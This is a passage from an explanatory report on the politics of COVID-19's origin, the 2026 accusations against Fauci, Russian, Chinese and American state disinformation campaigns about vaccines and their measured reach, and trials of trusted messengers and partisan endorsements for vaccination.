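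Kristian Andersen and four other scientists published the more influential paper, *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. They argued from the virus's genome that nobody had engineered it, and said they did not find any laboratory scenario plausible. On 30 April Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence that the virus came from the Wuhan institute, but he did not reveal the evidence.

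Andersen and his colleagues had been much less certain in private. According to The Intercept (2023), they suggested on a conference call on 1 February that a laboratory escape was the most likely explanation, but moved away from that view later that day when they began drafting the paper. Fauci and Collins, who followed the drafting, had been told of the doubts. *Did Fauci’s private diary entries contradict his public stances on lab leak* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Fauci's diary entry for 1 February, which records that nine of the 11 scientists on the call thought "deliberate insertion was possible".

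Republicans suspect that money explains the change, because Andersen had a grant application pending at the NIH. In sworn testimony quoted by The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter critical of him, Andersen said there was no connection, since independent experts had scored the application in November 2019. That score makes a bribe unlikely, but the NIH did not finalise the grant until May 2020, so he still had a reason to avoid offending the agency. Scientists can also change their minds quickly when they see new data. The paper's main fault was expressing so much confidence about a question that had divided its authors a few weeks earlier.

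Tuquero's article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact concludes that Fauci's private views largely matched his public ones. That is fair on schools and masks but generous to him on the origin of the virus. In April 2020 Fauci cited a study by virologists as evidence that the virus came from an animal, without mentioning the earlier doubts about this. PolitiFact itself had withdrawn a 2020 ruling that it was false to call the virus man-made.

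Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made in February 2021, but stopped on 26 May, the day Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report on the virus's origin within 90 days. Earlier that month, 18 scientists had written to *Science* asking researchers to take both the natural and laboratory origin hypotheses seriously. There had been no decisive discovery, but with Trump out of office, Democrats and scientists could more easily raise the possibility of a laboratory origin without seeming to support him.

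The table compares three polls. Their wording differs, so small changes between them mean little.

| Poll | Belief | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, March 2020 | Someone made the virus in a laboratory | 21% | 37% | 16 |
| Politico and Harvard, June 2021 | The virus leaked from a laboratory | 52% | 59% | 7 |
| The Economist and YouGov, March 2023 | The virus originated in a Chinese laboratory | 53% | 85% | 32 |

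The first poll predates Trump's claim about the Wuhan institute, so he did not create the partisan gap on his own. By 2021 a majority of Democrats also suspected that the virus came from a laboratory, and the gap in 2023 was wide because nearly all Republicans suspected this by then. Congress still agreed to look for the answer, and in March 2023 the House voted 419 to 0 to require the government to declassify what it knew about links between the Wuhan institute and the virus.

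Even some prominent Democratic appointees have changed their minds about the origin of the virus. *Biden COVID Czar Finally Admits Virus Came From Chinese Lab* (Welborn, 2026), a post on a conservative website, reports that Ashish Jha, who coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, now thinks a laboratory leak is likely. The parties now disagree less about the origin than about whether American officials, especially Fauci, share the blame.

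### The intelligence agencies' positions

American intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to each judgment to describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the conclusion. Low confidence means the information is scant, fragmentary or of doubtful credibility. Moderate confidence means it is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for high confidence. An agency can therefore judge one origin more likely while acknowledging that a few new documents might change its conclusion.

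| Body | Favoured explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies (2021) | Natural spillover | Low |
| FBI (2021) | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory accident | Low |
| CIA (January 2025) | Laboratory accident | Low |

The Department of Energy and the CIA had been undecided, and another agency still was in 2023. The agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon. The CIA's new director, John Ratcliffe, released its judgment days after taking office, but the review had begun under Biden. Officials said the CIA changed its position after re-examining existing evidence, and the agency still considered both origins plausible.

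German intelligence was apparently more certain than American intelligence. In March 2025 the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%. Successive governments kept the assessment secret. Without the underlying evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the Germans had information the Americans lacked or drew a stronger conclusion from similar material.

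The agencies share much of their information, so counting their conclusions as independent votes would be a mistake. If one misleading report reached five agencies, all five could make the same error.

### The accusations of 2026

On 18 June 2026, the day before she left office, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard released 67 documents totaling 391 pages. Her office stated its main charge in the title of *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, and also accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress in 2024.

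DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, compared the accusations with the documents. DiResta studies propaganda, and House Republicans had investigated her former research group at Stanford, so she is not a neutral party, but readers can check her references against the files:

- **Funding.** American money did reach coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, through EcoHealth Alliance. This was already public, and no document identifies a virus from that research that became SARS-CoV-2.
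- **Manipulation.** Fauci received an intelligence briefing in June 2021 and recommended scientists for analysts to consult. One official questioned whether they should take such advice from a policymaker. Others considered asking Fauci to review their assessment but decided that people would see him as having a conflict of interest.
- **Lying.** Gabbard quoted Fauci's denial that he had spoken to intelligence agencies about viral research, to his knowledge, in connection with COVID-19. In the transcript, he immediately went on to say that they had briefed him about possible laboratory activity.

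Gabbard also said that analysts who favoured a laboratory origin had suffered retaliation. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of orchestrating COVID cover-up* reports that one contractor claimed to have lost a job days after approaching her office. DiResta found no document that supported this, though the lack of one does not show that it didn't happen.

A May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre, weakens the early public case for a natural origin. It gave "equal weight" to a natural and a laboratory origin, according to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026). That same month Fauci told *National Geographic* that the evidence leaned very strongly towards a natural origin. Government scientists evidently disagreed more than the public could have known, although the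 report does not show that Fauci had read it.

In late July, news outlets reported a further statement from the White House. Khollam (2026), in *White House reignites COVID-19 lab leak debate with explosive claims against Fauci*, described it as a newly released summary of a House subcommittee's findings. Its scientific arguments were not new. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page that first appeared in April 2025, makes the same five:

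1. The virus has a feature that does not occur in nature. This presumably means the furin cleavage site, which is unusual in its family but not in coronaviruses generally.
2. All human cases stem from a single introduction. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argued in 2022 that there were at least two, but they later corrected an error that had made their evidence look stronger. A single introduction would be compatible with either origin.
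3. Wuhan has a major SARS laboratory with inadequate biosafety. This is the strongest of the five, but it shows only that an accident could have happened.
4. Researchers at the institute fell ill in autumn 2019. ODNI reported in 2023 that their symptoms could have had several causes and did not help to decide between the hypotheses.
5. Evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. Scientists found infected civets within months of identifying the SARS virus, so its absence counts for something. But the market's raccoon dogs went untested, and no direct evidence of an accident has surfaced either.

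Also that month, Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, published more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's diary, and the administration announced tighter rules for gain-of-function research.

Paul's committee then questioned Fauci on 29 July. Fauci said that Paul only wanted to have him prosecuted, and he declined to answer dozens of questions, citing his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. His lawyer called Paul's accusations "false and disgraceful". *Fauci invokes 5th Amendment in GOP-led hearing about COVID-19 origins* (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026) reports that more than 150 scientists defended Fauci in a public letter, and that there was no new scientific evidence for a laboratory leak. Fauci has said he is open to both explanations but finds more evidence for a natural one. The virologist Angela Rasmussen went further in Zeteo (2026), writing that the evidence points to animals at the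 market and is inconsistent with a leak. Her claim about a leak is too strong while China is withholding the laboratory records.

On 6 August the committee voted 8 to 5, along party lines, to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Chairman Paul's Contempt Resolution Against Anthony Fauci Advances Out of Committee*, 2026). According to PBS NewsHour, Paul sent the matter straight to the Justice Department because it would probably have failed in the full Senate.

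In November Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, asked *Nature Medicine* to investigate whether Fauci, Collins and the British scientist Jeremy Farrar had made undisclosed contributions to *Proximal Origin*. The biologist Sanders (2026) replied in *The NIH’s bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand* that the letter offered no evidence and that the journal should refuse. Bhattacharya has a personal history with Collins and Fauci, who tried to discredit his Great Barrington Declaration in 2020.

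### The cost to international cooperation

Australia's government called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic's origin in April 2020. China's ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put tariffs of 80.5% on barley, and over the following year it restricted imports of Australian wine, coal, lobster and timber. Chinese officials gave a separate commercial or safety reason for each measure, but few people in Australia believed them. China did not lift the barley tariffs until August 2023 and the wine tariffs until March 2024.

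Countries took less risk by asking for an investigation as a group than by asking alone. In May 2020 more than 130 countries sponsored a resolution at the WHO's annual assembly that called for a review of the response and a search for the virus's animal source, and China accepted it. The international experts who visited Wuhan in early 2021 had to work jointly with Chinese scientists, and their report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". But the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the hypothesis needed further study. When the WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories, China refused. By then officials in Beijing were also promoting stories about American laboratories.

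China objected to the WHO's proposal to inspect laboratories, while Trump accused the WHO of deferring to China. Trump began withdrawing the United States from the organization in 2020. Biden stopped the withdrawal, but Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office, citing the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its lack of independence and the size of American payments. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States had been the largest contributor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

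The other WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. Members left the hardest part of the negotiations to an annex, under which countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. Countries cannot sign the agreement until members have adopted the annex, and 60 must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The agreement does not give the WHO the power to order lockdowns or enter a laboratory.

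### Whether prevention required agreement on the cause

Governments did not need to know whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or an animal to guard against both possibilities. The world has had six respiratory pandemics since 1918: influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009, and COVID-19. Many virologists suspect that the 1977 strain came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was almost identical to one from about 1950. If they are right, research caused one of the six pandemics, or two if COVID-19 also came from a laboratory. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but neither count would justify ignoring laboratories or the trade in wild animals.

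Precautions can also be worthwhile against unlikely events. Suppose stricter rules for the most dangerous experiments lowered the yearly chance of another pandemic on this scale by 0.1 percentage points. Based on the WHO's estimate of 15 million deaths in the first two years, the rules would save an average of 15,000 lives a year (0.001 × 15 million), however COVID-19 began. Knowing the cause would still help governments decide how much to spend on each precaution and which practices to change first.

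Many kinds of prevention did not require agreement on the origin of the virus. China acted against both animal infections and laboratory accidents without conceding that either had caused the pandemic. It banned the trade in most wild land animals for food in February 2020 and tightened control of laboratories through a law that took effect in 2021. The United States paused some gain-of-function research in 2025, while its agencies still disagreed about the origin. The Pandemic Agreement covers both infections from animals and laboratory safety.

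International checks were harder because they required access to evidence that could expose someone to blame. Either a market or a laboratory origin would embarrass China, which had allowed the sale of live wild mammals in a crowded city and licensed the laboratories. After American politicians demanded compensation, Chinese officials had even less reason to open their records. The country or company responsible for an AI accident would have a similar reason to withhold its logs.

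Rules like those for investigating air crashes offer a partial remedy. Governments agreed in advance, through an international convention, that these investigations should aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and that the country where the aircraft was made may take part. Such rules do not guarantee openness, however. After a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators helped read its flight recorders, but three years later China had still not published a final report.

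## Foreign governments' disinformation about COVID-19

During the pandemic, governments argued in public about where the virus came from, and some also spread false stories in secret. Operators in Russia, China and the United States ran influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts by a state or its agents to shape opinion in another country. Investigators have traced several of these campaigns in detail but have much less evidence that any of them changed what people believed or did.

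### Russian campaigns against Western vaccines

Russian accounts were arguing about vaccines years before COVID-19. *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018) studied tweets from July 2014 to September 2017 and found that Russian trolls, who post under false identities to provoke others, promoted discord. *Russian Trolls Used Vaccine Debate to Sow Discord, Study Finds* (McNeil, 2018) reported that the trolls posted messages both for and against vaccines, and that some had also interfered in the 2016 presidential election. They apparently cared less about vaccination than about setting Americans against one another.

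During the pandemic, Russian disinformation campaigns sided with the American right. In November 2020, a small network of fake personas was posting on Gab, Parler and patriots.win, sites popular with right-wing Americans. Some of its cartoons showed Joe Biden and Kamala Harris vaccinating people by force. Investigators linked the network to the makers of a fake news site connected to Russia's Internet Research Agency, according to the Virality Project's *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022), a report by a partnership of American universities and research groups. Russian state media openly made similar attacks and contrasted Western vaccines with Russia's own Sputnik V, so Russia may have wanted to promote its vaccine as well as create discord.

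Fazze, a subsidiary of a British-registered marketing firm that operated mainly from Russia, ran the best-documented campaign. Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes two waves. In the first, in November and December 2020, fake accounts told people in India and Latin America that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn them into chimpanzees. The vaccine's developers had used a modified chimpanzee virus. Many of the posts used scenes from *Planet of the Apes*. Regulators in India, Argentina and Brazil still authorised the vaccine within weeks.

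In May 2021 Fazze next targeted Pfizer, circulating a document supposedly stolen from AstraZeneca, with a table that made Pfizer's vaccine look far deadlier than others. BBC journalists found that the table combined data from different sources, taken out of context. Fazze then offered popular video-makers in France and Germany a reported €2,000 to spread the claim without revealing who was paying. Mirko Drotschmann in Germany and Léo Grasset in France publicised the offer instead, as Zhang (2021) recounts in *Don’t blame Russian trolls for America’s anti-vaxx problem*. Influencers in Brazil and India posted the material but deleted it when journalists called. Facebook could not establish who had hired Fazze, so it is reasonable to suspect that the Russian government was involved, but this has not been proven.

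### China and Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick is an American army base in Maryland that once housed the country's biological weapons programme and where scientists now study viruses such as Ebola. In the 1980s the KGB spread a story that AIDS had come from there. A Russian military outlet was the first known publication to claim that COVID-19 came from America, according to an Associated Press investigation summarised in Axios' *How countries amplify COVID disinformation* (2021), but China soon took the lead in spreading the claim. By March 2020 Chinese diplomats and state media were suggesting that the virus was a weapon from Fort Detrick, and that American athletes had carried it to Wuhan at the Military World Games in October 2019. There is no evidence for either claim.

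Chinese officials returned to the claim when they came under pressure. On 27 May 2021, the day after Biden ordered his intelligence review, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian about a possible leak in Wuhan. He replied by asking what secrets Fort Detrick held, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. State television later broadcast an hour-long programme about the base, and a nationalist newspaper's petition for an investigation there, which took one click to sign, reportedly gathered 25 million signatures, according to the BBC's *Wuhan lab leak theory*.

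Most of this disinformation was open propaganda, but China-based operators also worked in secret. On 24 July 2021, two days after China reportedly rejected the WHO's plan for a second study, a Facebook user called Wilson Edwards appeared. He claimed to be a Swiss biologist and wrote that the United States was intimidating WHO scientists. Within a week, Chinese state newspapers were running headlines about the alleged intimidation. The Swiss embassy then announced that it had no record of a citizen by that name.

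According to the *November 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) by Meta, Facebook's parent company, the operators created the account about ten hours before its main post. Some 200 fake accounts "liked" the post and around 100 more linked to it, as did real employees of Chinese state infrastructure companies in more than 20 countries. Meta traced the operation to people in China, including employees of Sichuan Silence, an information-security firm. Meta did not say that the government had ordered the operation, though Chinese officials began interacting with the post less than an hour after it appeared.

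A long-running network of pro-China accounts that researchers call Spamouflage promoted Chinese vaccines in 2021 and claimed that Western ones had dangerous side effects, according to Miburo in *Spamouflage's Ill Will*. The network turned against Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca after reports that two Chinese vaccines had low efficacy.

The Fort Detrick story has continued to spread since the emergency ended. FDD's *China-Linked Social Media Network Seeks To Shift COVID Responsibility From China* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, identified at least 50 coordinated accounts and pages blaming American laboratories for COVID-19. They took figures from a June 2026 disclosure by Tulsi Gabbard about American-funded laboratories abroad and presented the laboratories as a secret weapons network. FDD infers a link to China from Chinese language settings, Chinese characters in a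 cartoon and similarities to Spamouflage. This evidence suggests a link, but it is much weaker than the technical evidence Meta had.

### The American campaign against Chinese vaccines

In the spring of 2020, the American military began its own covert disinformation campaign. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) drew on interviews with more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and contractors. It identified at least 300 Twitter accounts, posing as Filipinos, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Their slogan was Tagalog for "China is the virus", and they told people not to trust Chinese masks, test kits or vaccines. For about a year from March 2021, the main vaccine available in the Philippines was China's Sinovac.

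The campaign also targeted Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East. Accounts run from a base in Tampa, Florida, warned them that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied. Many Islamic authorities had said such a vaccine would be permissible anyway because it saved lives.

Military leaders feared that China was using gifts of medical supplies to win over American allies. One officer told Reuters that the United States had shared its vaccines poorly, so "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's". At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret order from 2019 let commanders bypass them. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had spotted the fake accounts. In spring 2021, the Biden White House ordered an end to anti-vaccine messages, but some deceptive posts about COVID-19 continued into that summer.

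In a June 2024 document, the Pentagon admitted to the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness and had made "some missteps", according to Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). But a spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the Philippine posts that Reuters quoted, and he would not say whether contractors were.

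### How many people the campaigns reached

A campaign can affect public health only if some people see its messages, believe them, and act differently as a result. Platforms have published figures mainly on the first step.

| Campaign | Accounts identified | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| Fazze, 2020–21 | 65 on Facebook, 243 on Instagram | About 1,000 likes on Instagram in total; fewer than 1,500 signatures on two petitions |
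| "Wilson Edwards", 2021 | 524 on Facebook, 86 on Instagram | Only a handful of real people outside the operation |
| US military, 2020–21 | At least 300 aimed at the Philippines, more than 150 run by Central Command | Tens of thousands of followers; views unknown |
| Fort Detrick network, 2026 | At least 50 accounts and pages | Little visible engagement |

In one week of December 2020, about 10,000 Instagram posts used Fazze's hashtags. The operation received 1,000 likes in total, so these posts got at most one like for every ten posts.

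These figures probably understate the disinformation's reach somewhat. People read many posts without liking them, and likes do not measure the audience for state television or newspapers. Platforms can only count the operations they catch, and they do not always disclose them. Facebook knew about the American accounts in 2020, but the public did not learn of the anti-vaccine campaign until 2024.

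Foreign campaigns still reached far fewer Americans than domestic ones. The Virality Project followed false and misleading claims about vaccines for seven months in 2021 and attributed most of them to a recurring group of Americans, including veteran anti-vaccine activists, wellness influencers and right-leaning political commentators. It judged that Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources had "far less" reach. Its analysts tracked notable incidents rather than a random sample of posts, so they could not calculate what share came from foreign sources. Renée DiResta, who helped lead the project, said in Axios' *Influencers played outsized role in pushing anti-vax conspiracies* (2022) that domestic influencers reached more people because they are real people whose followers already trust them.

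Much of the content that discouraged vaccination was not false. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments with Facebook data from early 2021. They estimated that sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged, such as news reports of rare deaths after vaccination, reduced Americans' intention to be vaccinated 46 times as much overall as flagged misinformation did. Flagged misinformation had a larger effect on each person who saw it, but far fewer people saw it.

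False stories also spread from the United States to other countries. First Draft's *Foreign anti-vaccine disinformation spreads to West Africa* traced conspiracy theories circulating there to North America, but cautioned that this was not evidence of government interference.

### Whether they changed beliefs or behaviour

China's Fort Detrick campaign probably changed beliefs, but mostly in China. Analysts told the BBC that it had made Chinese people more sceptical of foreign criticism while winning over few people abroad.

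Studies of vaccine misinformation from any source have reached different conclusions about its effect. *Lack of evidence for correlation between COVID-19 infodemic and vaccine acceptance* (2021) compared 146 million posts with a survey of 1.6 million Facebook users. Online interest in vaccines surged, but overall willingness to take one barely changed. However, the average would not show it if some people became more willing while others became less so.

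Comparisons of American states also conflict. *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021) found a correlation of −0.73 between the rate of misinformation in a state's tweets and the share of its people vaccinated by June 2021. But Republican states had both more misinformation and less vaccination, so partisanship may explain the correlation. *Misinformation versus Facts* (Lyu, Zheng and Luo, 2021) adjusted for demographics, education and the severity of the pandemic, and found no significant link between vaccination and the share of Twitter users associated with fake news.

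Wilson and Wiysonge's *Social media and vaccine hesitancy* (2020), the evidence most often cited that foreign disinformation campaigns do harm, compared vaccination in 166 countries. It used a five-point scale of how much foreign governments spread disinformation on a country's social media. Each extra point was associated with a drop of 2 percentage points a year in average vaccination coverage and a 15% increase in negative tweets about vaccines in the median country.

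This result has several weaknesses. The data predate the pandemic and concern routine vaccines. The scale records experts' opinions about foreign meddling in a country's politics, whether or not the messages mentioned vaccines. Foreign governments may also target countries that are already unstable, where clinics and public trust are failing for other reasons. The estimate also seems too large, since it implies that a country one point higher on the scale would fall 10 points behind in five years because of messages that were mostly about other subjects. A later review, *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, repeats the finding but notes a remaining risk of bias.

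It is also unknown how many Filipinos the American campaign deterred from getting vaccinated. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But vaccination had begun only in March, and many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a scandal over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016.

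### Whether small pushes matter in a divided country

One argument that foreign campaigns merely exploited American divisions is that the divisions came first. Republicans and Democrats already differed widely over the danger in mid-March 2020, when American politicians and television presenters were telling them different things. Foreign operators then copied the arguments they found. These operators were also poor at getting Americans to act. Spamouflage tried and failed to start street protests in the United States over COVID-19, whereas Michigan activists had drawn thousands of people.

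Distrust can also do harm without any false story, and removing every foreign account would leave that distrust in place. *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism* (2025) found that low trust in institutions and a tendency to believe misinformation each predicted scepticism about vaccines.

A small effect can matter, though, when a population is near the immunity threshold. In the earlier example of two groups that mostly keep to themselves, immunity of 90% in one and 60% in the other was just enough to end the outbreak. If disinformation lowered the second figure to 58%, each case would lead to 1.03 others and the outbreak would grow. But most places are not that close to the threshold, and nobody has shown that a foreign campaign changed vaccination rates by even 2 percentage points during the pandemic.

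Pakistan offers stronger evidence that existing divisions can magnify the effect of a shock from abroad. In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination programme as cover while hunting Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?*, by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, compared children of different ages in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Vaccination fell by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of extra support. According to a Cato Institute summary, the revelation made existing rumours more credible. But the story about the CIA was true, and militants also attacked health workers, so Pakistan is a poor guide to the effects of false stories on social media.

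The evidence suggests that foreign campaigns probably added little to the partisan gap in the United States, which Americans were widening themselves. Their effect is less clear in countries such as the Philippines, which depended on the vaccine the campaigns attacked and where researchers have measured far less.

### What would measure the effect

Researchers would first need to know who saw the posts. Platforms have records of this for the accounts they removed and, with users' consent, could link them to surveys and vaccination registries. In a similar 2023 study of the 2016 election, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched repeated surveys of American Twitter users to the accounts those users followed. They found no meaningful link between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure.

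No such study exists for COVID-19 vaccines. To reliably detect a fall in vaccination from 70% to 68%, researchers would need to compare more than 8,000 people who had seen the posts with as many similar people who had not.

When individual records are unavailable, researchers can study a sudden change in exposure. *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news* (Carrieri, Madio and Principe, 2019) compared childhood vaccination in Italian regions with better and worse internet access after a court wrongly linked a vaccine to autism in 2012. The Pentagon could make a similar study of the Philippines possible by releasing the dates, content and intended audiences of its posts. Researchers could then check whether people in the places the Pentagon targeted became less willing to take Sinovac's vaccine than other vaccines, which would help to separate the campaign's effect from those of shortages and the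 dengue scandal.

Official assessments of foreign disinformation may become rarer. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and closed the State Department office that tracked it, arguing that such work had led to the censorship of Americans.

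## Whether trusted messengers and cross-party endorsements changed minds

American influencers spread more false claims about vaccines than foreign governments did, partly because their followers trusted them. Researchers and health officials hoped to use the same kind of trust to promote precautions. A trusted messenger is someone an audience believes because of shared identity or standing, and who can therefore give advice the audience would otherwise reject. In several trials, such messengers made people more willing to be vaccinated, but most of the effects were small compared with the partisan gap, and some endorsements made people less willing.

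A messenger from the audience's own side might avoid the loss of support that Flores and colleagues found when rival politicians proposed a plan. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, add that people think harder about a message when it comes from someone they expected to oppose it. In their survey in August and September 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in Donald Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor's advice and 11% for Anthony Fauci's.

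### What people said they would do

Sophia Pink and four colleagues tested party endorsements in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. One group saw prominent Republicans, including Trump in a video, endorse the vaccine. Another saw endorsements from Democrats, including Joe Biden, and a third saw none. Among the unvaccinated, vaccination intentions were 7.0% higher after the Republican endorsements than after the Democratic ones, and 5.7% higher than with no endorsement.

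The Democratic endorsements also made Republicans who saw them less willing to encourage others to be vaccinated. In Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021), James Druckman, a member of the team, said respondents followed the Republican cues because "they would do what they were told".

In March 2021, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues recruited 387 Trump voters who were not fully vaccinated (*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, 2021). Some watched a video of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News, and others watched one of Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, giving five facts in its favour. Among those shown no video, 35% said they would not get vaccinated, compared with 34% of those who watched Frieden and 24% of those who watched Trump.

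Before the experiment, Republicans in a widely reported focus group said they would respond to the five facts and not to politicians. The experiment suggests that people may not know what will persuade them. But it was small, its main result barely reached statistical significance, and the two videos differed in content as well as speaker.

Shared religion can also make an expert more credible. In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (2021), Chu, Pink and Willer showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians a video in which Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, answered questions about the vaccines. Half were also told that Collins is a Christian and that many doctors are people of faith.

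The religious material raised trust in Collins by 8.4 points on a 100-point scale but raised intentions to get vaccinated by only 1.5 points. Both effects were larger among more religious people. All participants heard Collins recommend the vaccine, so the experiment measured only the added effect of the religious material.

### What people did

People who tell a survey that they will probably get vaccinated may never make an appointment. A few studies measured behaviour instead of stated intentions.

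In July 2020, after months of avoiding masks, Trump unexpectedly endorsed them in a television interview. Konechni (2026) studied the response using a survey that questioned the same Americans repeatedly. Republicans became 5 percentage points more likely to report wearing a mask, while Democrats' behaviour did not change, according to PsyPost's *Trump's 2020 pivot on face masks changed Republican behavior*. This closed about 40% of the gap between the parties on that survey's measure. Republicans did not become more convinced that masks worked, so they seem to have just followed Trump's example.

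The study was not a randomised trial, and infections were also rising that summer. Konechni checked that people interviewed before and after the endorsement had followed similar trends beforehand, and that similar jumps rarely appeared around randomly chosen dates. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but respondents were reporting their own behaviour.

Larsen and colleagues ran a randomised trial that counted actual vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 on a 27-second YouTube advertisement made from news clips, including one of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They chose Trump-leaning counties where fewer than half of residents were vaccinated, and randomly picked 1,014 of them to receive the advertisement. It was shown 11.6 million times and reached about 6 million people.

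The average county that received the advertisement recorded 103 more first doses than it otherwise would have. That is about 104,000 extra doses across all 1,014 counties, at roughly 93 cents each. Cash payments in a Swedish trial cited by Larsen and colleagues cost $24 per extra dose. If everyone who took a first dose completed the course, the advertisement would have prevented 839 deaths, at $115 per death prevented.

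The estimate of 103 extra doses per county is very uncertain. Its standard error is 79, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about 50 fewer doses to about 260 more. Larsen and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks only for an increase, and the P value was still 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05. At the low end of their 90% range, each extra dose would have cost about $59. When they measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the result was no longer significant even by their looser standard. The advertisement probably helped, but the estimate of 93 cents per extra dose is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

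The effect also seems to have been absent where Trump was most popular. Counties where he had won less than 69.4% of the vote gained 259 more doses than counties where he had won more. Since the average gain across all counties was 103, this implies a gain of about 230 in the first group and none in the second. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people in the most conservative places faced more social pressure against vaccination. They did not test an advertisement without Trump, and they acknowledge that one might have worked as well.

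### Doctors and nurses on Facebook

The largest trial of doctors' messages took place in late 2020, before most people could be vaccinated. In the trial, reported in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021), doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos asking people to stay at home for the holidays. Facebook showed the videos to about 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas, in randomly chosen postal districts in 13 states. The researchers targeted three-quarters of the districts in half of the counties and a quarter of the districts in the other half.

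In the three days before each holiday, travel relative to February 2020 was about 1 percentage point lower in the heavily targeted counties than in the lightly targeted ones. The share of districts targeted differed by only 50 percentage points between the two groups, so the effect of targeting a whole county might be nearer 2 points. The videos had no effect on the share of people who left home on the holiday itself.

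Over the two weeks beginning five days after each holiday, recorded infections were 3.5% lower in targeted districts (95% interval 0.7% to 6.2%). Most districts had similar infection rates beforehand whether or not they were targeted, which makes it more likely that the videos caused the difference. Taken alone, the drop after Thanksgiving could have been due to chance, and the benefit did not last beyond the two weeks.

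Breza and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of the doctors' videos between Republican and Democratic counties. But they had dropped 60 rural, strongly pro-Trump counties from the Christmas campaign after a few extremely hostile political comments at Thanksgiving. The Thanksgiving figures show no sign that the videos raised infections in those counties. The doctors therefore had some success across party lines during a bitter transfer of power, but the Christmas results leave out the counties where the researchers most feared a backlash.

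### Endorsements that failed or backfired

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. The results suggest that relying on politicians is risky. In October 2020, nearly 15,000 people said how likely they were to take a free, safe and effective vaccine approved through a fast-track process. Learning that Trump had endorsed it reduced willingness by 9 points on average. Strong Republicans became more willing, but Democrats became much less willing.

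In the same experiment, Fauci's endorsement raised willingness by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When he and Trump both endorsed the vaccine, the negative effect of Trump's endorsement disappeared, and so did the partisan division it caused. The question described a fast-tracked vaccine arriving within weeks, just before an election, when many Democrats feared Trump would rush approval. His endorsement might have put off fewer of them at another time.

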